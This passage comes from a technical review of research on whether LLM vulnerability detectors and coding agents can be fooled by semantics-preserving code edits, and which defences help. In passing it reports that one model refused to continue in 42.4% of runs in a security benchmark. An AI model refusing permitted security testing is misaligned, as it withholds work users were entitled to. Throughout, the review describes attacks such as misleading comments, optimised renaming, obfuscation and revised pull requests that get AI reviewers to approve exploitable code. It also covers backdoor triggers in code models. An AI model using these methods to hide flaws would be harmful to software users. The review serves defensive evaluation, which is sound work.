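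Both descriptions can be true. Suppose that renaming flips 20% of detected memory errors and 60% of detected injection flaws, while comments flip 60% of the memory errors and 20% of the injection flaws. Both types then have an average flip rate of 40%, even though each edit flips one type three times as often as the other. In that case, which type is more fragile depends on the edit.

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lost almost all their detections, so every vulnerability type with a reasonable number of detections was fragile, and the types could differ very little. Llama kept only 5 of its 1,552 detections through all five edits with transferred text, so any type with 50 detections must have lost at least 45. Qwen kept 7 of its 1,121, so a type with 50 must have lost at least 43.

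Differences between vulnerability types are also hard to see when very few detections flip. Transferred names flipped fewer than 5% of CodeAstra's detections, so no large group of flaws can have had a high flip rate under that edit. GPT-5-mini would be a better model for comparing types because it lost an intermediate share of its detections, 44%, to at least one edit.

Sun and colleagues include a CWE label for each function in their dataset, so other researchers could calculate rates for each type of vulnerability, with sample sizes and confidence intervals. They would first have to exclude wrongly labelled functions, because these could be concentrated in certain types.

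### What 20 detections can show

Suppose a detector finds 20 flaws of one type and none of these detections flips after an edit. With 95% confidence, this result rules out only flip rates above about 14%. If the true flip rate is *p* and the samples are independent, the chance of seeing no flips is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is 5% when *p* is 13.9%. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of samples, gives an upper limit of 15%. To bring the limit down to 1%, a tester would need about 300 detections without a flip.

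The problem gets worse when researchers compare many types. Suppose a test has ten types with 20 detections each, and every type has a true flip rate of 10%. Each type has a 12% chance of showing no flips, so there is about a 73% chance that at least one will appear completely robust, even though all ten are equally fragile.

Thornton's test included four Java cryptography programs, too few to estimate a detection rate precisely. If a single model finds two of four flaws, the 95% interval for its true detection rate runs from 7% to 93%. Thornton's 50% rate seems to combine up to 20 verdicts from up to five models. These verdicts aren't independent, because all the models were tested on the same four programs, and two unusually hard programs could account for the entire result.

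A sample with only four flaws is even less useful for measuring flips, because a model that detects two of them can only have a flip rate of 0%, 50% or 100%.

A useful comparison needs many more samples. A tester needs about 80 detections of each type to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a flip rate of 20% from one of 40%. If the detector finds 30% of flaws in clean code, the tester needs about 270 vulnerable samples per type. Sovrano and colleagues searched six years of CVE records and found only three types with at least 100 suitable vulnerabilities, although they accepted only flaws fixed by changing a single source file.

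Grouping related types gives larger samples but can hide differences between them. In the invented example above, the two types combined have 37 flips among 170 detections, a rate of 22%, which is close to the rate for SQL injection but far from the rate for missing authorisation. When one type supplies most of a group's detections, the combined rate mostly reflects that type.

### Local patterns

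Li, Xu and colleagues attribute the good results in CORRECT to simple, fixed patterns. An out-of-bounds write often looks much the same in different programs, but whether a request needs authorisation depends on what the application is for.

But a flaw's type doesn't determine how much of it is visible in one place in the code. In one of the paper's examples, CVE-2017-7875, a function stores a message's length in a variable that is too small. If the message is too long, the length wraps round to a small number, so the program reserves too little memory and then writes past the end of it. This flaw is both an incorrect calculation and an out-of-bounds write, so its category depends on which step the labeller chooses.

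The repair fixes the memory error by using a larger variable. When Li and colleagues showed GPT-4o only the repaired function, it still reported a vulnerability, but of a different type. Its explanation was that a request for memory might fail and leave the program with a null pointer. The function that requests the memory ends the program if the request fails, but GPT-4o wasn't given that function, so it raised a false alarm.

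In the obfuscation study, Li and colleagues instead attribute fragility to local patterns, arguing that memory errors are sensitive to obfuscation because detecting them depends on small details such as bounds checks. The two explanations are compatible, since a detector that recognises the usual form of a flaw could do well on clean code and badly once an edit changes that form. If this is right, well-detected types should be especially fragile when an edit rewrites the vulnerable lines, but not when it adds text elsewhere. Testing this would require flip rates for each type under both kinds of edit.

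### Flaws that span several functions

Li and colleagues suggest that predictions for reentrancy, arithmetic errors and weak randomness change often because a model has to combine information from several functions. This probably makes detection harder in large projects. It explains their Solidity results less well, because those files average only 35 lines and four functions, so a model can read all the relevant code at once.

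Whether a type often involves several functions doesn't separate difficult types from easy ones. Sovrano and colleagues say that seven of the ten most dangerous types of 2024 often involve several functions. These seven include out-of-bounds reads and writes, which belong to one of the best-detected categories in CORRECT, and SQL injection, which belongs to a less well-detected category. The number of functions an individual flaw involves may matter more than the number its type usually involves. Researchers could test this by writing the same flaw once within a single function and once across several, then comparing detection and flip rates.

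### Missing checks

Models may also be worse at detecting missing code than at recognising dangerous code. This can't be the whole explanation, because many null-pointer dereferences and out-of-bounds writes also result from missing checks, and models detect both fairly well.

A better explanation for why access control flaws are hard to detect is that the required rule is often not stated in the code. In `set_score`, the array's size shows which slots are valid, but code that returns an order rarely states which customers may see it. The detector has to infer that rule from names, comments or other parts of the program.

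This could also make access control more fragile, since an attacker can change names and comments. In Liu and Gao's experiment, false assurances that a check existed lowered recall for several models, which supports the general mechanism but doesn't show that access control is affected more than other types. The most direct evidence is the Java program in which three commercial models missed an authorisation flaw only when the code had adversarial comments. Those 3 misses, out of 14 new ones among commercial models in Thornton's test, are a good reason to study the type further, but a single program is too little evidence to generalise about authorisation flaws.

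### Timing

Thornton argues that models miss race conditions because they don't consider what could change between two steps, and miss timing leaks because they consider what code computes but not how long it takes to run. Both explanations are plausible, but each is based on a single program, and both programs are among those with contradictory counts.

Static analysis tools could detect every flaw in the benchmark, so the code must contain some pattern that a fixed rule can recognise. A model could in principle learn the same pattern without reasoning about time. Race conditions fall under CWE-691, which had one of the highest scores in CORRECT (0.681). That category also includes infinite loops and other flaws, so its score may be a poor guide to race conditions.

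For smart contracts that depend on the current time, Li and colleagues again attribute gains in detection to the removal of misleading clues, and losses to obfuscation hiding important ones. Either could be true in a given case, but an explanation chosen after seeing whether detection rose or fell doesn't help predict for which vulnerability types detection will be fragile.

They also suggest that verdicts change more often in Solidity because models were trained on less of it. The much higher detection rate on the original Solidity files doesn't fit this explanation well, although short files and the small number of vulnerability types may have made detection easier despite the limited training data.

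### Evidence by type

The evidence on clean code is stronger than the evidence on flips for almost every vulnerability type. The F1 scores in the table are the best reported in CORRECT, and the detection rates in short programs come from Thornton.

| Type | Detection on clean code | Flips after an edit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors, such as out-of-bounds access and use-after-free | F1 of 0.700 for the category that contains them | Many changed verdicts under obfuscation, but no rate by type | Moderate that they are easier than average with context; low on flips |
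| Null-pointer dereference | F1 of 0.667 for its category | Many changed verdicts under obfuscation, but no rate by type | Moderate on detection; low on flips |
| Integer errors | F1 of 0.713 for incorrect calculation | Changed verdicts in Solidity, but no rate by type | Moderate on detection; low on flips |
| Injection | 89% to 100% in short programs; F1 of 0.605 for its category in real projects | No rate by type | High that results depend on the code and test; very low on flips |
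| Access control | F1 of 0.605; 75% and 95% in two sets of four short programs | Many changed verdicts under obfuscation; three models fooled by comments in one Java program | Moderate that it is difficult in real projects; low that it is fragile |
| Reentrancy and unchecked calls | 58% for all Solidity types together | Many changed verdicts, with more files per type than in other languages | Low on both |
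| Cryptography | 100% of seven Python programs; 50% of four Java programs | No rate by type | Very low on both |
| Race conditions and timing leaks | Missed by three and four of five models, on one program each, with contradictory counts | No rate by type | Very low on both |

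## Are larger models, reasoning models and agents harder to fool?

Stronger models and agents often find more vulnerabilities, but published tests don't show that they are harder to fool. In an October 2026 experiment, rewriting code in ordinary ways cut the success of some of the strongest available agents by about 40% on average. Earlier comparisons are hard to interpret because a detector that finds more flaws also has more detections to lose.

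### The claimed boundary at 8 billion parameters

Model size is usually measured in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In their obfuscation study, Li and colleagues tested models with 7 billion to 671 billion parameters and reported that those below 8 billion lost many more detections, while growth beyond 8 billion brought little further improvement. Yet in their summary of the same results, they state that models with at least 8 billion parameters often lost detections at a higher rate than smaller ones.

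Of the 15 models, only Qwen2.5-7B and a reasoning model of the same size and family fall below the boundary. The two models with exactly 8 billion parameters are both Llama models, so even if the gap is real, it could reflect a difference between Qwen and Llama. Finding a boundary would require testing several models of different sizes from one family.

Another problem with the comparison between families is that Li and colleagues divide lost detections by all cases, as they did when comparing languages, rather than by the flaws each model had found. The last column of this table, calculated from their detection rates, gives the average share of the 565 original files in which each family's models found the right type of flaw.

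| Family | Rank by lost detections per model | Flaws found in the original files |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1 (most) | 36% |
| Llama | 2 | 26% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 31% |
| Qwen | 4 (fewest) | 21% |

DeepSeek found the most flaws and lost the most detections under attack, while Qwen found the fewest and lost the fewest. We would expect roughly this pattern if all four families were equally fragile. Llama is the exception, since it found fewer flaws than the OpenAI models but lost more of them. Li and colleagues conclude that Qwen is especially susceptible, which contradicts their ranking.

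Other experiments don't show a clear benefit from size either. In the test by Sun and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did only slightly better than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, while the small GPT-5-mini did best. In Thornton's experiment, misleading comments had no significant effect on either commercial or open models.

### Does reasoning make a detector more fragile?

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models do better on clean code, but that in the Qwen and Llama families they lose more detections after obfuscation.

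Their detection rates don't support the claim about clean code. Six of the reasoning models have an ordinary counterpart, and Li and colleagues tested each pair in four languages, for 24 comparisons. The reasoning model found a larger share of the flaws in 8 comparisons, a smaller share in 13 and the same share in 3.

Over all 565 files, the Qwen reasoning models found about 2% fewer flaws than their ordinary counterparts, and the Llama ones about 4% fewer. The reasoning models therefore did not lose more flaws simply because they had found more. Dividing losses by the number of flaws found is a fairer comparison, but it leaves the gap about as large as before. In these two families, the reasoning models were more fragile and did not make up for it by finding more flaws.

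Whether DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 looks more fragile than the ordinary V3 depends on how the loss is measured. In C files, virtualisation lowered R1's detection rate by more percentage points. But R1 had found more flaws to begin with, and it lost at least 83% of those detections, compared with at least 94% for V3.

Reasoning itself may not have caused the losses in Qwen and Llama. DeepSeek made those reasoning models by training existing ones further on text from R1, so writing out their steps is not the only way they differ from the ordinary versions. In the output-prediction tests of *CodeCrash*, step-by-step reasoning made the same models less vulnerable to misleading comments.

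### Copilot and Codex on 40 files

Li and colleagues also tested two coding agents, GitHub Copilot running GPT-5 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5-Codex. For each of the four languages, they chose the five files on which obfuscation had most reduced the 15 models' detections and the five on which it had most increased them.

This choice makes any newly tested system look more robust than it is. Suppose 15 detectors find the flaw in each of 128 files, and obfuscation then makes each detector lose 30% of its detections at random. On the five files with the most losses, about 55% of the detectors will miss the flaw by chance. A sixteenth detector that is just as fragile will lose only about 30% of its detections on those files, so it will seem far more robust than the others.

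The paper calls the agents "substantially more robust" than general-purpose models, but its sixth finding is that obfuscation affects the two groups almost identically. These files are not enough to establish either claim. A fair comparison would run the agents and the models on a new random sample and divide each system's losses by its own detections.

Even on unedited code, the agents did not consistently outperform models used without an agent. On the original versions of the 20 files chosen for losses, Copilot found the right type of flaw in 18 and Codex in 15, while DeepSeek-R1 found it in 17 without an agent and o3-mini in 15. The agents kept most of their detections under most techniques, but under one technique Copilot lost two of its five Solidity detections and Codex lost three. With five files per language, each file changes the detection rate for that language by 20 percentage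 points.

Li and colleagues then put DeepSeek-V3 inside Copilot to separate the effect of the model from that of the agent around it. On the five C++ originals chosen for losses, DeepSeek-V3 found two flaws on its own and two inside Copilot, while GPT-5 inside Copilot found four. This suggests that the model matters more than the software around it. They also warn that a model may lose some of its ability inside an agent built for another model, but the evidence for this comes from a single file in each of the two languages they examined.

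### The agents of late 2026

The best evidence on current agents comes from *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026). Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues asked whether software owners could rewrite their code to slow down attackers who search it with AI, but they measured the same thing as a robustness test: whether an agent still finds a flaw after an edit that leaves the flaw in place.

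The tasks came from CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities in open-source projects. The agent received a project's whole codebase and was told that it contained a vulnerability, but not what the vulnerability was or where to find it. To succeed, the agent had to write an input that crashed the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one. This test is much harder to pass by luck than a yes-or-no question.

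A language model rewrote each codebase in 21 ways that imitate changes developers commonly make. The model had no information about where the flaw was, so it could not tailor the changes to hide it. Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each program, ran its tests and confirmed that the known triggering input still worked. They also spent 48 hours fuzzing the originals (feeding them large numbers of generated inputs) and checked that the rewritten programs gave the same outputs. Of the 63 rewrites they inspected by hand, 58 were equivalent to the original and the other five differed only in how they handled null values.

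They tested seven models with three harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools. The last column shows how much the success rate fell, as a share of the original rate.

| Model and harness | Success on original code | Average success on rewritten code | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 63% | 37% | 41.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | 53% | 32% | 39.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Claude Code | 48% | 22% | 55.3% |
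| GPT-6 Sol, Claude Code | 30% | 17% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 27% | 18% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 27% | 18% | 33.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol, DeepSeek Harness | 20% | 12% | 42.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 17% | 12% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 10% | 6% | 38.0% |

Average success fell from 32.8% to 19.1%. Six simpler edits of the kind used in older robustness tests lowered it only to 26.9%. These drops are net changes in success, not attack success rates.

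The results for GPT-6 Sol show particularly clearly that a better harness made the model much more skilled without making it noticeably harder to fool. Depending on the harness, it solved between 20% and 53% of the original tasks, but the relative drop in its solve rate stayed between 39.6% and 44.5%.

Greater capability is still useful when code has been rewritten. GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex succeeded more often on rewritten code than six of the nine combinations did on the original code.

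The table also seems to support Wu and colleagues' suggestion that higher accuracy may go with weaker robustness, since Mythos 5.2 had one of the highest original rates and the largest fall. However, GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex had already solved all of these tasks, which may have favoured that combination on the original code. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the test on eight random tasks with three of the combinations, the order reversed. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 45.2% of its success, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 52.7% and Opus 5, the weakest of the three, 68.9%. The figure for Opus 5 is very uncertain because it had succeeded in only two of its 24 runs (8.3%) on the original code.

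The main experiment was small too, with success rates consistent with about ten tasks run three times each. Zhu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.004, the lowest their test can give with nine combinations. This is good evidence that the rewriting hurt agents on these tasks, but the test treats each combination as a unit, so it doesn't measure how much the result would vary with other tasks.

More computation didn't close the gap between success on original and rewritten code. Zhu and colleagues tested this using GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex and six kinds of rewriting that had worked especially well against it. With four times the budget, success on rewritten code was still about 20 percentage points lower than on the original. More reasoning greatly improved the agent's performance but did much less to make it harder to fool. Raising the reasoning effort from none to high increased success on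 the original code from 20% to 63.3%, but success on the rewritten code never exceeded 33.2%. At maximum effort, rewriting still reduced the agent's success by 43% in relative terms. Because only the effort changed, this is a cleaner test of reasoning than comparing separately trained models.

These results have limited implications for real products because the agents could read the source code but were not allowed to build or run the project. In 80% of the failures that Zhu and colleagues analysed, the agent submitted an input that triggered nothing and stopped. In the rest, it used up its budget. An agent that could run the program would have seen that the input failed and could have tried another.

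### Which systems have been tested?

Other recent benchmarks show something about how well agents find flaws, but much less about how well they resist deception. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models on 265 code changes, nearly all of which had introduced a real vulnerability. An agent got credit only if it explained the cause of the flaw. Recall ranged from 32.5% to 78.1%, and 23 of the flaws were missed by every model.

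The same study tested two security tools while keeping the underlying model fixed. OpenAI's Codex Security, used to scan changes without running the code, lowered recall by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised recall by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, at a higher cost. These results don't measure robustness, because the researchers didn't edit the code to hide the flaws.

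In *MobileCybench* (2026), five agents triggered flaws in 28.8% of test configurations when they had only an obfuscated mobile app, and in 32.8% when they could also see the source code. The small difference suggests that these agents cope fairly well with routine obfuscation, but nobody had chosen the obfuscation to defeat them. The result is also harder to interpret because Claude Opus 5 refused to continue in 42.4% of its runs, and we can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have understood the code.

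A robustness ranking of models may not carry over from one agent framework to another. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested four models in two frameworks and found no ranking that held in both. Their agents repaired software problems instead of looking for vulnerabilities.

Agents that can run code can still be fooled. In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an attacker who could revise a rejected change got a reviewer based on Claude Sonnet 5 to approve exploitable code in 20.8% of 159 cases, and one based on GPT-5.5 in 15.7%. The revisions could change the program's behaviour, so these rates are not comparable with those for semantics-preserving edits.

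| System | Published evidence | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 in coding agents | Success fell by 34% to 55% after rewriting (Zhu and colleagues) | Resistance, without running the code |
| Copilot with GPT-5 and Codex with GPT-5-Codex | 40 files selected by other models' changes (Li and colleagues) | Resistance, but inconclusively |
| Pull request reviewers based on Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 | Approved exploitable changes in 20.8% and 15.7% of cases (Gong and colleagues) | Resistance to revised code |
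| Codex Security and the Defending Code harness | Recall on 265 unedited changes (Yang and colleagues) | Skill only |
| Claude Security, GitHub's AI Scan and Google's Big Sleep | No published test with adversarial edits | Resistance unknown |

Google's vulnerability-finding agent, Big Sleep, found a flaw in the database software SQLite before the flaw reached a release. This is evidence of skill, as is a vendor's count of the vulnerabilities its scanner has found, but neither measures how many flaws the tool would miss if someone had tried to hide them.

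### Confirming a flaw by running the code

Some systems report a flaw only after triggering it. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA held from 2023 to 2025, teams built systems that had to find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. *ATLANTIS* (2025) describes one of these systems. To score for a discovery, a system had to submit an input that triggered the flaw (*PatchIsland*, 2026).

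Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues (2025) describe in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* how they built the system that came fourth among the seven finalists. The system found 28 vulnerabilities, six of them previously unknown, and repaired 14. These results show that automated systems can find and confirm real flaws, but the contest did not compare their success on original and adversarially edited versions of the same code.

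Confirmation is very good at removing false alarms. Suppose a detector flags the repaired version of `set_score`. It can call the function with slot 5000 while a memory checker watches for invalid writes. The function returns without writing anything, so the detector drops the warning. If the detector runs the same test on the original version, the checker reports the invalid write and a developer gets a working demonstration of the bug.

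But the detector has to flag a function as possibly vulnerable before testing it. If an edit makes the model label the code safe, the test may never run. If the model flags a share *p* of the real flaws and confirms a share *c* of those, its recall is *p* × *c*, which can't be higher than *p*. Confirmation can lower recall, because the system discards real flaws that it fails to trigger.

An independent search can recover some of the flaws the model misses. A fuzzer, for example, might try slot 5000 without using any information about the function's purpose. If the fuzzer finds a share *z* of all flaws independently of the model, the two together find a share of 1 − (1 − *pc*)(1 − *z*). In this invented example, there are 100 real flaws, the model confirms three quarters of those it proposes, and the fuzzer finds 30% of all flaws.

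| | Before the edit | After the edit | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by the model | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Proposed and confirmed | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Found by the model with confirmation, or by the fuzzer | 72 | 51 | 29% |

Confirmation leaves the relative loss at 50%, while the fuzzer reduces it to 29%. The calculation assumes that the edit doesn't affect the fuzzer. This is reasonable for renamed local variables and ordinary comments, but less so for heavy obfuscation, which can make a program slower or its flaws harder to reach.

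The fuzzer must also be independent of the model. According to *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026), five of the seven finalists gave their fuzzers inputs written by a language model, and three used fuzzing results to help the model write inputs. Combining the two in this way probably finds more flaws overall. But if a model alone decides which parts of a program to fuzz, an edit that misleads the model can also steer the fuzzer away from the flaw.

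Fuzzing works best for flaws that cause a visible failure, such as a crash. A missing authorisation check usually produces a normal-looking response, so a fuzzer would need a rule about who may see what in order to detect it. Static analysis can catch some of these flaws if someone has written a suitable rule, and like fuzzing, it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

In the pull request experiment, being able to run code helped the reviewer much more when it knew what to test. The reviewer, based on Sonnet 5, could run code but still approved 33 exploitable changes. When Gong and colleagues gave it a demonstration of each vulnerability and told it to run that before deciding, it caught 29 of the 33. A reviewer of new code normally has no such demonstration, because nobody has found the flaw yet.

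## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

The most reliable defence is to delete text that the compiler ignores and then give the code to the detector, which has very little downside. Defences against renamed variables and inserted code are either weaker or have been tested only against attackers who didn't try to get around them. A separate static analyser can catch some vulnerabilities that the model misses, but ordinary-looking rewrites of the code can hide vulnerabilities from the analyser too.

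### Removing text that the compiler ignores

Sun and colleagues built a filter that deletes comments and preprocessor lines. It made three of their five edits (comments, blocks the preprocessor discards, and unused macros) completely ineffective on the three models they tested, but it leaves renamed variables and unreachable code unchanged.

How much the filter helps therefore depends on how well those two edits work. If they flip as many verdicts on filtered code as on unfiltered code, complete resistance is at least 100% minus the sum of their success rates and at most 100% minus the higher rate. This table applies these bounds to text transferred from the surrogate model.

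| Model | Complete resistance without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.6% | 10% to 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% | 6% to 40% |
| CodeAstra | 5.0% | 23% to 28% |

An attacker who has the model's weights does better. Unreachable code optimised on CodeAstra flipped 97.5% of the model's detections, so with the filter CodeAstra would keep at most 2.5% of them.

The filter changes a lot of ordinary code, since 57.0% of the functions contain comments. Its effect on vulnerable functions hardly matters without its effect on safe ones, which Sun and colleagues also measured:

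| Model | Recall, original | Recall, filtered | False-alarm rate, original | False-alarm rate, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4% | 23.6% | 11.0% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 33.7% | 16.8% | 18.0% |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 69.1% | 70.0% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | not reported | 36.2% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | not reported | 54.4% | 56.2% |

Sun and colleagues see these shifts as a drawback, because a filter that changes verdicts on unattacked code may introduce new errors. But the totals look harmless or even favourable. Qwen found slightly more flaws with fewer false alarms, and CodeAstra raised fewer false alarms at the same recall. Llama's higher recall came with six more false alarms among 500 safe functions, so part of its gain may come from flagging more code overall.

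Deleting preprocessor lines requires more care than deleting comments. A program might define the size of the `scores` array in a macro, and without that line a reader can't tell which slots are valid. Running the preprocessor would avoid this problem, because it replaces each macro with its value and drops inactive blocks. But it needs the project's build settings, which datasets of isolated functions lack.

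### Four defences against misleading comments

Thornton tested four defences on four of the commercial models:

- Comment stripping deletes all comments.
- Two passes run the model once with comments and once without, and report a flaw if either run finds it.
- Anomaly warnings use about 30 text patterns to spot suspicious comments, then alert the model to them.
- Static-analysis hints give the model the findings of a static analyser and ask it to check them.

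| Defence | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek Chat | GPT-5.2 | Perplexity Sonar Pro | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 93.0% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| Comment stripping | 96.9% | 89.0% | 95.9% | 91.0% | 93.2% |
| Anomaly warnings | 96.9% | 92.8% | 96.9% | 93.8% | 95.1% |
| Two passes | 97.2% | 94.5% | 97.2% | 95.5% | 96.1% |
| Static-analysis hints | 97.2% | 96.6% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 96.9% |

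The first row isn't a fair baseline for the others. Thornton made 4,646 runs with defences, or about 290 for each combination of defence and model, compared with at most 100 per model without a defence. The figure of 290 is consistent with a test that repeats the first 30 programs several times with different kinds of comments. Those programs were easier on average than the rest, and the repetition would make them about half the runs instead of 30%.

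The anomaly warnings recovered none of the flaws that the models had missed without a defence, so they can't have raised detection on the same programs. Yet the detection rate with warnings is 2.6 points above the baseline. Compared with the rate for anomaly warnings instead of the baseline, the rate is only 1.8 points higher with hints and 1 point higher with two passes.

Thornton also reports that the hints recovered 27 of 57 baseline misses (47%), while two passes recovered 20 and stripping recovered 17. But the baseline detection rates imply only about 27 misses in total, so it is unclear what the 57 include.

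The hints also had an advantage because static analysis tools could detect every flaw in the benchmark, so an analyser could point the model to the right answer each time. In a real project, hints can help only with flaws that the analyser finds. They may do harm elsewhere if the model takes the lack of a warning as a sign that the code is safe. This concern is realistic because false assurances from an analyser lowered recall in Liu and Gao's experiment.

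Thornton advises against comment stripping because it "actually hurts", based on a four-point drop in one model, DeepSeek Chat, from 93.0% to 89.0%. Stripping the comments leaves essentially the same programs as the uncommented versions in the main experiment, where DeepSeek also scored 89.0% and Thornton treated the same four-point difference as statistically insignificant (p = 0.22). Claude and GPT-5.2 scored higher with stripping than with no defence.

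Stripping comments could still impair detection on code that is less self-contained. In Rahman and Sakib's bridge experiment, models diagnosed far more flaws with the original comments than without them, although some of those comments revealed the answer.

Two passes need twice as many model calls and probably raise more false alarms. If each pass wrongly flags 10% of safe functions, and the errors are independent, 19% will be flagged at least once. Thornton included no safe programs, so the real increase is unknown. Some of the gain may come from having a second try. Running the model twice on the same version would test this.

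### Comments that the attacker can revise

A warning in the prompt costs nothing and seemed to work well against Thornton's fixed comments. Telling the commercial models to treat comments as untrusted cut the number of flaws they newly missed because of adversarial comments from 14 to 4. Prescribing a step-by-step method instead cut it only to 10.

Such warnings did much less against an attacker who could read the detector's explanation and revise the comments. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tried four defences in this setting:

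- The prompt tells the detector to base its verdict only on the code.
- The detector must also analyse the code first, and may change its verdict only if it finds a real mistake in that analysis.
- A separate model call analyses the code with all comments removed, and the detector starts from that analysis.
- Another language model deletes any comment whose claims it can't verify from the visible code.

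The two defences that only change the prompt gave limited protection, while the other two made the detectors substantially harder to fool. This is probably because a model can't ignore text that is already in its input. Asking it to analyse the code first leaves the comments in its input, whereas a separate call never receives them.

Both of the stronger defences can still fail, and each adds a model call. In one, a detector that reads the comments can still overturn the separate analysis. In the other, the filtering model reads the attacker's text and might be misled by it.

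Wu and Nita-Rotaru reject deleting every comment because comments help detection. But their filter would also remove some helpful comments, such as a true one that all callers of `set_score` check the slot number, since nobody can verify it from the function alone.

### Voting and repairing names

Deleting comments does nothing about renamed variables, so Sun and colleagues also tried voting. They made five copies of each function, randomly renamed up to two names in each copy, and took the majority verdict. The idea is that random changes will disrupt the attacker's carefully chosen name. It barely worked against names optimised on the model itself:

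| Model | Attack success rate without voting | With voting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 34.6% |
| CodeAstra | 85.4% | 82.7% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 16.3% | 14.6% |

They conclude that the optimised names withstand small random changes. There is a simpler explanation: most copies still contain the attacker's name. In a function with ten names, renaming two at random replaces the attacker's in only 20% of copies. The chance that at least three of five copies lose it is

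10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%.

Replacing every local name would always remove any chosen by an attacker, but it would also remove useful clues. Detectors missed more vulnerabilities when Li and colleagues replaced names and strings with neutral labels. Voting also has a drawback, as it takes five model calls per function.

*Evaluate-and-Purify* (Mu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes a more selective approach, based on the observation that renaming attacks tend to produce names no programmer would choose. Its defence, EP-Shield, is a 7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on examples from GPT-4. It scores how natural the names in a function look, from 1 to 5, and replaces suspicious names with ones that fit what the code does. The repaired code then goes to the original detector.

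The tests used three small fine-tuned classifiers and four renaming attacks. The table gives the share of successful attacks on vulnerability detection that each defence undid. The last two columns cover RNNS, an attack that was not used to train either defence.

| Classifier | Extra training on attacked code | Repair by GPT-4 | Repair by EP-Shield | Extra training, new attack | EP-Shield, new attack |
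|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 92.2% | 98.2% | 95.9% | 73.0% | 99.5% |
| CodeGPT | 88.5% | 95.8% | 93.4% | 66.0% | 97.3% |
| PLBART | 87.5% | 86.1% | 87.2% | 82.4% | 87.3% |

EP-Shield held up against the new attack, while models given extra training lost between 5 and 23 points. This agrees with Risse and Böhme's finding that training on one kind of edit gives little protection against another.

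The test set may have been too easy. Mu and colleagues had GPT-4 repair more than 50,000 attacked samples, dropped those where the repair failed to restore the correct answer, and kept about 46,000. They trained on half of these and tested on the rest. If the discarded samples had been included and EP-Shield had failed on all of them, its score would be about 88% instead of 95.9%. However, GPT-4 should score 100% on samples it had already repaired, and it scores lower, so it isn't clear how strictly they filtered the test half.

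If the defence treats any function scoring 1 or 2 as attacked, it wrongly flags 3.9% of unmodified functions. Raising the threshold to 3 increases this to 7.3%, and raising it to 4 increases it to 62.3%. The threshold therefore has to stay low, which an attacker can exploit by choosing more natural names. Beam-Attack, a renaming method not designed to evade the filter, still produced names scoring 3 or more in 23% of its successful attacks on PLBART. Mu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the filter.

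A language model can also rewrite the whole function to try to remove unusual structure. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) reports tests in which ten models rewrote code containing backdoor triggers, which are patterns that an attacker has trained a model to react to. Rewriting disrupted one simple inserted trigger 78% to 99% of the time, but the best of the ten models disrupted only 48% of triggers made from equivalent code structures. The attacks in this report don't use planted triggers, so these percentages may not apply to them. According to the study, large models are also too expensive as a standard defence because they must rewrite all the code that a detector reads.

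### Training on attacked code

Adversarial fine-tuning trains the model on attacked functions with the correct label, so that it learns to ignore the edits. Sun and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on clean vulnerable functions, attacked versions covering all five edits, and 500 safe functions. They then optimised new text against the trained model in their only adaptive test of a defence.

| Edit, optimised on the model itself | Attack success rate before training | After training |
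|---|---|---|
| Renamed variable | 43.5% | 89.6% |
| Comment | 42.0% | 0.2% |
| Discarded block | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Unused macro | 65.5% | 16.9% |
| Unreachable code | 86.7% | 68.2% |

Complete resistance rose from 0.13% to 3.88%, while recall on clean code fell from 31.0% to 24.7%. The training worked best on text that a filter could have deleted, but it made renaming attacks far more effective. The increase in their effectiveness is unlikely to be chance, because it is much larger than the variation between samples in Sun and colleagues' repeated renaming attacks.

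They suggest that training made the model more sensitive to names, but this mostly restates the result. They attribute the loss of recall to an overcorrection towards "vulnerable" on suspicious-looking code, but a model biased towards "vulnerable" should flag more vulnerable functions, not fewer. They don't report the false-alarm rate after training, which would help to show what changed.

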